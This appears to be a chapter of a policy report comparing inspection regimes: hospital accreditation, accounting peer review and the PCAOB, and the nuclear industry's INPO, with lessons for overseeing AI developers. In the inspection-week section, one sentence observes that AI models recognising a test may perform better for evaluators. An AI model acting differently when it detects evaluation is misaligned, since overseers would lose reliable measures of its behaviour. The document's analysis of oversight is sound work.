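Few hospitals could survive long without Medicare's money, so they take the inspection seriously. But the government is then relying on the judgement of a private body whose income comes from the hospitals it inspects.

### From the standards to the next visit

The Joint Commission writes its own standards with advice from clinicians and other experts. CMS checks that they are at least as strict as Medicare's conditions, and reviews later changes before they take effect. Each standard breaks down into smaller requirements that an inspector can check. For example, a standard on medicines may require staff to label any syringe they fill but don't use straight away.

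Between visits, the hospital scores itself against the standards and tries to fix any shortfalls. Many hospitals also hold mock surveys, in which staff or hired consultants act as inspectors.

The board's inspectors, called surveyors, arrive without warning 18 to 36 months after the last visit. A team usually includes nurses, a doctor and someone who understands buildings and fire safety. It spends several days at a large hospital.

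Surveyors spend much of their visit on tracers, in which a surveyor picks a current patient and follows his path through the hospital. For a 70-year-old man who came in with pneumonia, the surveyor might read his record, then go to the emergency department and ask a nurse how she confirmed his identity before giving him an antibiotic. The surveyor might then ask the pharmacist how he would have found out about a penicillin allergy. On the ward, the surveyor might ask a nurse at what blood pressure she would call a doctor, and compare her answer with the hospital's policy.

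A hospital can have an excellent policy that its night staff have never read, and a surveyor can discover this by talking to them. A tracer on the right ward might have exposed the slow phone calls before the gallbladder patient died. But surveyors can follow only a few patients and tend to pick complicated cases, so tracers can't show how often something goes wrong.

The surveyors grade each finding by how likely it is to hurt someone and how widespread it is. Findings range from limited, such as one unlabelled syringe, to widespread, such as unlabelled syringes in every operating theatre. The surveyors also decide whether any problem is a condition-level deficiency, meaning that it is serious enough for the hospital to fail one of Medicare's conditions, such as the one on infection control.

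The hospital usually has 60 days to show that it has corrected the problems. For the riskiest ones, it must also explain how its leaders will prevent a recurrence. A condition-level deficiency normally leads to a second visit within about 45 days. The Joint Commission then accredits the hospital, accredits it subject to another visit, or issues a preliminary denial, which the hospital can contest. Nearly all hospitals are eventually accredited, even though surveyors almost always find problems.

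### When the inspectors are in the building

An unannounced visit should let surveyors see an ordinary week, but staff soon know they are there. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used the surprise timing of these visits to test whether inspection affects patients. They compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during a Joint Commission visit with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it.

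Of the patients admitted during a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers put the gap at 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 patients. At major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points, or about one fewer death for every 260 patients.

Hospitals don't choose the inspection week and patients don't know about it, so the two groups of patients should be alike. The researchers found that they were similar in number, illnesses and treatment. They also shuffled the visit dates at random 1,000 times, and the real dates gave a larger drop in deaths than 99.5% of the shuffles. This makes the study one of the best on whether inspection itself changes what happens to patients. The effect may still be tiny, since plausible values range from 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points.

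What the staff did differently is harder to establish. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that infection rates and most of the other safety measures the researchers checked did not change, and that the benefit faded soon after the surveyors left. The researchers suspect that people concentrate harder when someone is watching. By one estimate in Healthcare Dive, large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths if they sustained the improvement all year, but nobody has shown that staff can stay on alert that long. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, the Joint Commission urged hospitals to work out what they do differently in inspection weeks and keep doing it.

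Surveyors therefore see hospitals performing slightly better than usual. AI models that recognise a test may cause a similar problem for their evaluators. Hospital surveyors can partly avoid the problem by checking records from before they arrived. A nurse who takes a patient's blood pressure on time while a surveyor watches can't honestly change the record of when she took it last month.

### What a second inspection finds

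CMS has checked accreditors' work by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of an accreditation visit. These validation surveys are a back-check, meaning they independently repeat part of a reviewer's work. Their main result, the disparity rate, is easy to misread.

The regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, include a worked example. State inspectors revisit 200 facilities and find condition-level deficiencies at 60 of them. The accreditor had found comparable problems at only 22 of those 60, so it missed serious problems at 38. CMS divides 38 by all 200 facilities to get a disparity rate of 19%, but the accreditor missed 63% of the facilities with serious problems.

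From 2000 to 2002, state inspectors revisited 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had inspected, and found serious deficiencies at 157. The Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those 157, or 78%. CMS's method would have put the disparity rate at only 25%, because it divided the 123 by all 500 hospitals. In 2004 GAO told CMS to change the way it measured disparity.

Later disparity rates were higher. The National Center for Health Research, commenting on a proposed federal rule, cited CMS figures of 46% for hospitals and 57% for psychiatric hospitals. At the hospital rate, accreditors missed at least 46% of the sampled hospitals that had a serious deficiency, and a larger share if some hospitals had none.

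These figures don't prove that accreditors are careless, because conditions change between inspections and state inspectors also make mistakes. A fire exit that was clear in March may be blocked in May. A fair test would also measure how often two state teams disagree about the same hospital. But ordinary disagreement should also produce many cases in which the accreditor finds a serious problem and the state doesn't, and the disparity rate doesn't count those.

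The disparity rate alone is a poor guide to how much danger accreditors overlook, because some of the faults they miss are much more dangerous than others. Plunkett, in *2020 Report to Congress*, lists missed problems with the building, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. CMS says that in a very small sample of psychiatric hospitals, accreditors mostly missed faults in documentation and communication, such as a failure to give patients a required notice, which is much less dangerous than poor infection control.

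CMS suspended the repeat inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and its 2025 report still relied on results from before then. CMS is now phasing the inspections out. Under a rule that takes effect on 16 June 2027, state officials will instead watch accreditors' surveyors during their inspections, according to ASHE, a society of hospital engineers and building managers. Hospitals will no longer have a second full inspection soon after the first. CMS tried this approach in 30 surveys in 2019, with observers scoring the surveyors' skill and knowledge.

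An observer can spot things that a repeat inspection can't, such as a surveyor who asks leading questions. But surveyors will know that someone is scoring them, and Barnett and colleagues' results suggest that people do better work when watched. The observer will also mostly see the same rooms and patients as the surveyor, so both may miss a blocked exit. CMS could keep a few independent repeat inspections to find out whether surveyors do equally well when nobody is watching.

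### Why hospitals rarely lose accreditation

Accreditors very rarely withdraw accreditation, even from hospitals with serious problems. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that about 350 accredited hospitals had violated Medicare's requirements in 2014, and that the Joint Commission had revoked accreditation in fewer than 1% of such cases.

Some of this restraint is justified. The process gives hospitals time to fix problems, and patients are better off if a hospital starts cleaning its instruments properly than if it loses its accreditation. An accreditor may also hesitate to threaten the only hospital in a rural county. The number of denials also makes accreditors look more lenient than they are, because some hospitals leave before a decision and CMS counts those voluntary withdrawals separately.

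A hospital accreditor has a commercial reason to be lenient, because a hospital that loses its accreditation stops paying fees. Four accreditors had approved hospital programmes in 2021, so a dissatisfied hospital could also switch to another one.

Medical Laboratory Observer's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz* reports that some facilities kept their accreditation after CMS had terminated them from Medicare or Medicaid over quality and safety. These cases are difficult to defend because an accreditor couldn't have been trying to protect federal funding that the facilities had already lost.

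A hospital that loses accreditation can, in principle, stay open. State inspectors can take over, and CMS decides whether Medicare keeps paying. But accreditors seem to treat withdrawal as a last resort, which leaves them few penalties between a correction plan and withdrawal.

Publishing inspection reports would be a milder penalty than withdrawing accreditation. Patients and local newspapers could see that surveyors had found the same infection problem on two visits, even if the hospital stayed accredited. In 2017, CMS proposed requiring accreditors to publish their reports, but it dropped the idea after concluding that federal law prevented it.

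### Selling advice to the hospitals they inspect

Some accreditors, or companies connected to them, also sell hospitals advice on how to pass inspections. People who know the standards well can help a hospital find real dangers. But a surveyor who finds that a client hospital was badly prepared embarrasses her employer's consulting business. Hospitals may suspect that buying the advice will get them a gentler inspection, whether or not that is true.

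CMS proposed tighter rules for accreditors in early 2024 and published the final version, *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest*, in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* reports that the final rule covers nine accreditors and more than 9,000 providers.

Accreditors may not run mock surveys for a facility before its first inspection or in the 12 months before its re-accreditation is due, according to RISE's *CMS tightens oversight of accrediting organizations*. They also may not warn facilities of an upcoming visit, which CMS says some had been doing. Surveyors must take the same basic training as state inspectors and disclose their relationships with facilities each year.

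An accreditor can't avoid the consulting rules by moving the work to another company. The accreditor ACHC explains in *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) that fee-based consulting includes services from a consulting division or a separate business entity.

The ban on mock surveys is still fairly weak. On a three-year cycle, an accreditor could sell a hospital mock surveys for up to two years and then inspect it in the third. The hospital would remain a valuable customer throughout. A complete ban would remove this conflict of interest, and hospitals could still buy advice from firms that don't accredit them.

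### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals compared

Lam and colleagues tested whether patients do better in accredited hospitals, using 4.2 million Medicare admissions to 4,400 hospitals. Accreditors had inspected 3,337 of the hospitals, and state agencies had inspected the other 1,063. The researchers looked at 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for the hospital's size, region and type.

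| Result | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Medical patients who died within 30 days | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Surgical patients who died within 30 days | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Medical patients readmitted within 30 days | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Surgical patients readmitted within 30 days | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' average rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant by the researchers' standard, and patients rated the state-inspected hospitals higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those with other accreditors. The researchers concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality.

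That conclusion seems a little too strong. The difference in medical deaths is about one in every 250 patients, and it missed significance only because the researchers used a stricter threshold to account for testing several outcomes. They were right to do so, but missing that threshold doesn't show that the effect is zero. The difference is also more than three times the average effect of an inspection week in Barnett and colleagues' study. Lam and colleagues' data therefore can't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

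The study also included only inspected hospitals, so it tests whether private inspectors do better than public ones but can't show what would happen without inspections.

The two groups of hospitals also differed greatly in size. About 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones, and only four state-inspected hospitals had 400 or more. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this, because there are so few large state-inspected hospitals to compare with the large accredited ones. The researchers also expected better-funded hospitals to choose accreditation, which would make accreditation look more useful than it is.

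Accreditation's defenders point to a bias in the opposite direction. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that the study didn't properly account for how ill patients were. Billing records show that a patient had pneumonia but not how badly he was struggling to breathe. If accredited hospitals treat sicker patients, the study would understate the benefit of accreditation.

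Pellegrini also argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is supposed to improve. This is partly fair, because a working fire door might save 20 lives in a rare disaster and never affect the figures for pneumonia. But accreditors also inspect how hospitals give medicines, prevent infections and plan for patients to go home, and it is reasonable to expect some effect on deaths and readmissions.

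### Whether accreditation measures paperwork

Lam and colleagues suggest that accreditation may do little for patients because accreditors focus on things like policies and procedures instead of results. A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether this kind of checking helps.

*External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016) searched for rigorous studies on behalf of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Only two met its criteria, and it rated the evidence from both as very uncertain.

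In one trial of 20 public hospitals in South Africa, researchers randomly chose which hospitals would join an accreditation programme. Over two years, the average score on the accreditation standards rose from 48% to 78% in the hospitals that joined and stayed at 43% in the others. But across eight separate indicators of the quality of care, the median improvement was only 2.4 percentage points, and only one indicator clearly favoured the hospitals that joined. The trial didn't measure deaths.

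This is roughly what critics would expect, since the hospitals got much better at meeting the standards without improving much on the other measures. But the trial was small and may have been too short for better procedures to affect care. Only one of the nine hospitals in the programme had become accredited by the end.

The other study tracked infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, across English hospitals before and after a programme of infection-control inspections. Infections were already falling, and the inspections didn't clearly make them fall faster.

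Less rigorous studies are more encouraging. Pellegrini cites a count of 170 accreditation studies, of which 135 had favourable results and four had negative ones. The 2021 systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen found benefits, five found none and no study found overall harm. But counting studies gives a weak one the same weight as a strong one, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

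Some of the positive results are easy to explain in other ways. In *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, Korean researchers found fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes in the three years after hospitals became accredited than in the three years before, but treatment may have been improving everywhere over those years. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, compared how reliably accredited and other hospitals gave recommended treatments. Lam and colleagues describe the accredited hospitals' advantage in that study as marginal, and four of the study's five authors worked for the Joint Commission.

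Research from Denmark better answers the charge that accreditation measures only paperwork. Lam and colleagues cite a study of 31 Danish hospitals in which fully accredited hospitals had lower mortality and shorter stays than partially accredited ones, though readmissions were about the same. Inspectors had visited both groups, so the comparison tests whether their verdict is useful to patients, and it seems to be. As with Edwards's surveys of peer review, good management could explain both the full accreditation and the better outcomes, so the study doesn't show that accreditation saved lives. But if the inspectors' findings predict deaths, they must reflect more than paperwork.

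Accreditation can therefore be useful even if it doesn't improve care much. An accurate verdict would help a patient choose between two hospitals, or a regulator decide which to investigate. But nearly every hospital passes American accreditation, so the verdict barely distinguishes between them. The graded findings would be much more informative.

The Joint Commission has accepted part of the criticism. In 2025 it announced Accreditation 360, a revision of its hospital programme that took effect in January 2026. The revision removed 714 requirements and replaced the National Patient Safety Goals with 14 National Performance Goals. Hospitals have less to document, and surveyors should have more time for the requirements that remain.

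The cuts also bring the Joint Commission's standards closer to Medicare's own conditions, the minimum they must meet. The 2026 federal rule requires accreditors to match their baseline standards to those conditions. Accreditors and state inspectors will increasingly check for the same things, which makes it less likely that patients at accredited hospitals will do noticeably better than patients at state-inspected ones.

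Researchers could also use the revision to test whether the old requirements helped patients. They could compare deaths, infections and readmissions at the Joint Commission's hospitals before and after January 2026 with those at hospitals whose inspectors changed their requirements less. If patients do just as well without the 714 requirements, many of those requirements probably added paperwork without improving care.

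## Competing firms that inspect one another

In accounting and nuclear power, reviewers have often come from other companies in the same business. They know the work well, so they are hard to fool. But a reviewer may want to damage a competitor, or may go easy on it in the hope of getting the same treatment later. America's largest accounting firms seem to have gone easy on one another, while nuclear operators have been tougher.

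### How one accounting firm reviews another

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. Since the 1970s, American accounting firms have also checked one another's audits. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main association, runs the programme, and each firm has a review every three years.

The firm under review chooses and pays its reviewer, usually another accounting firm. The reviewer must be independent of the firm and have recent experience of similar work. A firm may not review the firm that last reviewed it, so two firms can't swap reviews.

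Suppose a hypothetical firm of 30 accountants in Ohio audits small companies, charities and town governments. The reviewer first studies the firm's quality control system, including how it trains staff and supervises their work. She then picks a sample of finished audits and reads the files. The sample covers different partners and kinds of client and leans towards riskier work. It must include certain audits that many people depend on, such as those of pension plans.

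For each audit, the reviewer asks whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. If a charity reported $2 million in promised donations, for example, the file should show how the auditors checked that the donors had promised the money.

The reviewer grades the firm as a whole as pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. One bad audit doesn't necessarily lower the grade if the reviewer thinks the quality control system is sound. A committee of other accountants then examines the report and can require the firm to train its staff, or to have an outsider check its next few audits before it issues them. Most states require peer review for a licence to do audits, so a firm can't easily refuse.

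Accounting firms, even the largest, still review one another's audits of private companies, charities, pension plans and local governments. Until the early 2000s, a similar programme covered audits of companies listed on the stock market.

### Deloitte's clean review of Arthur Andersen

In 2001, five accounting firms audited nearly all large American companies. One of them, Arthur Andersen, audited the energy company Enron, which filed for bankruptcy that December after admitting it had overstated its profits. According to Accountancy Age's *Deloitte to review Enron audit* (2001), another of the five, Deloitte & Touche, had just finished a peer review of Andersen and wanted to do more work because of Enron.

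The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review* reports that Andersen had also asked for extra scrutiny. The Public Oversight Board, which monitored peer review for the industry, sent three or four of its own auditors to watch, so Deloitte had good reason to be careful. Deloitte looked at 240 audits and gave Andersen a clean opinion, as it had at the previous review in 1998.

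Deloitte did find some faults. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists poor documentation of some procedures, weak communication with clients' audit committees, and problems with the letters in which a client's managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. These seem minor next to Enron. Deloitte kept its clean opinion even after extending the review to Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron.

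Deloitte was judging whether Andersen's system was sound overall, so a clean opinion did not mean that all 240 audits were good, or rule out a disastrous one. In 2023, government-backed inspectors found serious deficiencies in about a quarter of the audits they examined at the largest firms. They had picked mostly riskier audits, and standards had changed since 2001. But even at a fifth of that rate, about 12 of the 240 would have been seriously deficient.

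Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had already examined peer reviews of the five largest firms. They thought the reviews often contained major mistakes and that the final assessments often ignored them, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised in CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002). The SEC never finished the staff's report, which a spokeswoman said "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt became chairman in August 2001. Pitt had earlier worked as a lawyer for all five firms, but the newspaper had no specific information that he had cancelled the report.

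Peer review probably still had some value. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (2005) that accounting firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones, so clients evidently found the reviews informative. The system may have worked better for smaller firms, which had hundreds of possible reviewers and might never deal with the same one again. The five largest firms could choose only one another if they wanted a reviewer of their own size, so a harsh reviewer could expect to deal with the same people again.

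In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had effectively ceased to exist. Most of its publicly traded clients had moved to the other four large firms, including Deloitte.

### The public inspector

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 and gave the job of checking listed companies' auditors to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the board members and supervises the PCAOB. The PCAOB's inspectors are full-time employees, so they don't have to worry that a firm they criticise will inspect them next.

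The PCAOB inspects firms with many listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The law requires it to publish a report on each inspection, although it keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

The most widely used figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditors gave their opinion without enough evidence to support it. The latest reports, published in August 2026, cover inspections in 2025. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates:

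| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

The first four firms, the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8%, down from 20% a year earlier. Other auditors did much worse. The PCAOB put the rate for all the firms it inspected at 39% in 2024, and its inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

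Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, so the deficiency rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB points out in its 2026 report on Deloitte. For example, an auditor who never counted the stock in a warehouse has done a bad audit even if all the stock was there.

These figures make the old clean opinions look generous. But nobody had peer reviewers and public inspectors examine the same audits, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the reviewers.

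### The leaked inspection list

A firm that knows which audits the inspectors will read can tidy up those files and leave the rest alone. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes how senior people at KPMG, which had done badly in earlier inspections and wanted better results, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. They then had staff review and revise some of the files after KPMG had issued its opinions.

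The lists allegedly came from PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG or wanted to. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, one brought confidential material with him when he joined the firm, then got more from an inspector who later joined KPMG too. A third PCAOB employee allegedly leaked inspection plans while looking for a job there.

KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's order and paid $50 million. The order also found that its auditors had shared answers to training exams, including some required by an earlier SEC order. Some auditors had changed the pass mark on the exam server, and at times passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct.

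Replacing peer reviewers with public inspectors removed the fear of a hostile review in return, but some inspectors still hoped to work for the firms they inspected. It would help to restrict inspectors from moving to those firms, and to choose some of the audits for review only when inspectors arrive, so that those choices can't be leaked in advance.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

A public inspector also depends on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and required it to cut its staff, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB* puts the 2026 budget at $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4%. The new chair, Demetrios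 Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog article asks whether the Big Four's much better results in 2025 came from better audits or a softer regulator. It puts the odds that chance alone explains the improvement at one in 14,000. Firms can challenge findings in a draft report, first with the board and then with the SEC. In 2025 the board dated all four firms' reports the same day, but in 2026 the dates spanned nine weeks. The article suggests the board may have been removing findings, but says this is speculation because the process is secret.

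Some evidence also suggests that the improvement is real. The Big Four's rate had already fallen from 26% to 20% before the new board arrived, and BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence, improved too. The 2025 figure also has a precedent, since Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives the Big Four's rate in 2020 as 12%. EY credits its own results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Alternatively, inspectors may have picked less risky audits, which would lower the rate even if neither the audits nor the inspections had changed.

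Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because they see only the final findings. The PCAOB could help by publishing how many draft findings it drops each year, without naming the clients.

The board is also changing what it inspects. Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality control systems (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). In September 2026 the board voted to ease its new quality control standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes in November, before the standard was due to take effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

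Judging a firm by its quality control system seems risky. Deloitte's clean opinion on Andersen was a judgement of this kind. Inspectors need to read enough files to find out whether a system that looks good on paper leads to good audits.

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI would need final government approval for its standards, so a change of government could weaken it much as one weakened the board.

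### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had closed it off in time, but nobody made sure that the staff at Three Mile Island learned from the incident.

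Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, many utility executives thought a nuclear plant was much like a coal or gas plant and left others to run it day to day, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. A presidential commission concluded that following the government's rules wasn't enough and that the industry should also "set and police its own standards of excellence". Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

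INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that these visits took place roughly every 17 months. They are now about two years apart. The team includes INPO staff and people on loan from other plants. They watch operators in the control room, follow maintenance crews and interview managers. If a crew is replacing a pump, for example, the team checks whether the workers follow the written procedure and stop when a step doesn't make sense.

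The team compares what it sees with INPO's standards, which are stricter than the legal minimum. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5. The visitors take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO sends every plant reports on incidents elsewhere, such as one caused by a faulty valve that other plants may also have.

INPO has no legal power over the plants, so it relies on other pressures:

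- Chief executives see how their plants compare. At an annual conference, they attend a closed session that ranks plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Claims Journal (2010) reports that attendance at the meeting on INPO's evaluations is mandatory and that executives of poor performers must answer for them.
- A bad rating costs money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums.
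- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can fine a utility or shut down its plant.

The ranking seems to get executives' attention. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at the company's two Cook nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

INPO's early history also shows how much it needs the regulator. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. While the plant was closed and losing money, INPO told the owner's directors that the company's management still wasn't good enough, and its top executives soon left.

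GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports, but could not take copies or base enforcement on them. In 1982, though, the NRC had reduced one kind of special team inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes self-regulation as a surprising success. His explanation, reflected in the title, is that an accident at one plant could ruin every other operator. The US government's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives much the same reason for the utilities' commitment to INPO.

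American nuclear plants run much better than they used to. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have at full power, and since the early 2000s they have produced about 90%. Output is partly a measure of safety, because a plant with frequent faults keeps shutting down. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that this is only weak evidence that any one reform worked.

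It is much harder to show that INPO caused the improvement. Every operator joined, so researchers have no similar plants outside the programme for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators got better simulators, and staff gained years of experience. Some poorly performing plants later closed, which raised the industry average.

Ownership may have mattered too. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), compared these reactors with the others and found that their safety improved after the sales. INPO evaluated both groups throughout, so its evaluations can't explain the difference.

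INPO's teams have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had continued for years despite INPO's visits and the NRC's inspections.

INPO keeps its ratings secret, so outsiders can't test its judgement by checking whether plants with poor ratings went on to have more faults. INPO has probably helped, since it spreads warnings quickly and can embarrass a chief executive directly, but nobody can say by how much.

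### Shared fate, competition and leniency

Shared fate is a good explanation for the difference between the two industries. Nuclear operators have a strong reason to care how well other companies run their plants, because a serious accident at one plant might turn the public and the government against all nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act also requires the owners of every reactor to contribute, potentially more than $150 million per reactor, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

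Utilities also had little to gain from one another's troubles. When INPO began, most sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territory, so the Ohio plant's customers couldn't switch to the Georgia utility. Accounting firms compete for the same clients, and Andersen's collapse brought its rivals a lot of business. AI developers that test one another's models are more like the accounting firms in this respect.

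But the chance to win Andersen's clients should have made Deloitte a harsh reviewer, and it gave a clean opinion. Mutual leniency is a better explanation. A firm that failed a rival could expect the same treatment at its own review, and all the large firms would suffer if clients started to doubt their audits. Reviewers lost very little by missing a rival's bad work. Shared fate can therefore also encourage leniency if rivals think hiding problems will protect their common reputation. Plant operators have less reason to be lenient, because hiding a cracked pipe doesn't stop it from leaking.

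The accounting firms also shared some of the consequences of Enron's collapse, since all of them had to accept oversight by the PCAOB. But the law that created the PCAOB came only after the damage, and in 2001 few partners at Deloitte would have expected the collapse of another firm's client to end self-regulation for every firm.

Other dangerous industries show that sharing a fate isn't enough to make companies act as though they do. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the oil industry's trade association had resisted stronger safety rules for years before the 2010 blowout. After the blowout, the government temporarily halted deepwater drilling by every company, not just BP.

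The chemical industry started a safety programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cites research that credits the programme's success mostly to peer pressure between executives. But Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies.

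INPO has several protections against leniency that the accounting firms' programme lacked. Its permanent staff lead the evaluations, and the visiting reviewers come from several plants, so two utilities can't easily trade favours. INPO ranks the plants, so some must come last, whereas every large accounting firm could get a clean opinion. The NRC inspects the same plants, so a lenient rating could embarrass INPO if the regulator finds problems that INPO's team missed.

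Large accounting firms published the opinions from their peer reviews, while INPO keeps its ratings confidential, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why peer review worked badly in accounting. Confidentiality may even make INPO tougher, because a team might hesitate to give a plant a rating of 4 if publishing it could frighten neighbours and investors. It also lets chief executives criticise one another without causing a panic.

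The confidentiality that allows this frankness also keeps information from the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already privately warned the plants. In one case, workers had set relief valves wrongly at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway, since people living near a reactor can't read INPO's warnings. INPO's evaluations remain secret too. In response to a 2019 Freedom of Information Act request for INPO records, the NRC (2019) withheld the reports in full after INPO said they were confidential commercial information.

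## Who appoints, pays and checks the reviewers

Accounting firms chose and paid the rivals that reviewed them. In most private checks, too, the organization being checked pays. Hospitals pay their accreditors, and factories pay the firms that certify their safety systems. It seems fair that whoever creates a risk should pay for checking it. But the organization that pays usually also chooses the reviewer, and can choose a different one next time.

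### Leniency without bribes

Suppose a factory pays an engineer $5,000 each year to inspect its boilers, and she finds a slightly worn valve. If she fails it, the factory has to stop work for a week, and its manager may hire someone else next year. If she passes it, probably nothing will happen. Nobody has bribed her, but she has a reason to decide that the valve will last, and she may not notice that this has affected her judgement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

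Clients can also make reviews more lenient by choosing among honest reviewers. Suppose all the inspectors in a region are honest, but half are strict and fail 30% of the factories they see, while the other half are lenient and fail 10%. The factories start out evenly divided between the two groups. A factory that fails picks a new inspector at random, and a factory that passes keeps the one it has. Factories leave strict inspectors three times as often, so the lenient ones end up with three-quarters of the business. The overall failure rate drops from 20% to 15%, even though the inspectors' standards haven't changed and the factories are no safer. Real owners could find a lenient inspector much faster by asking around.

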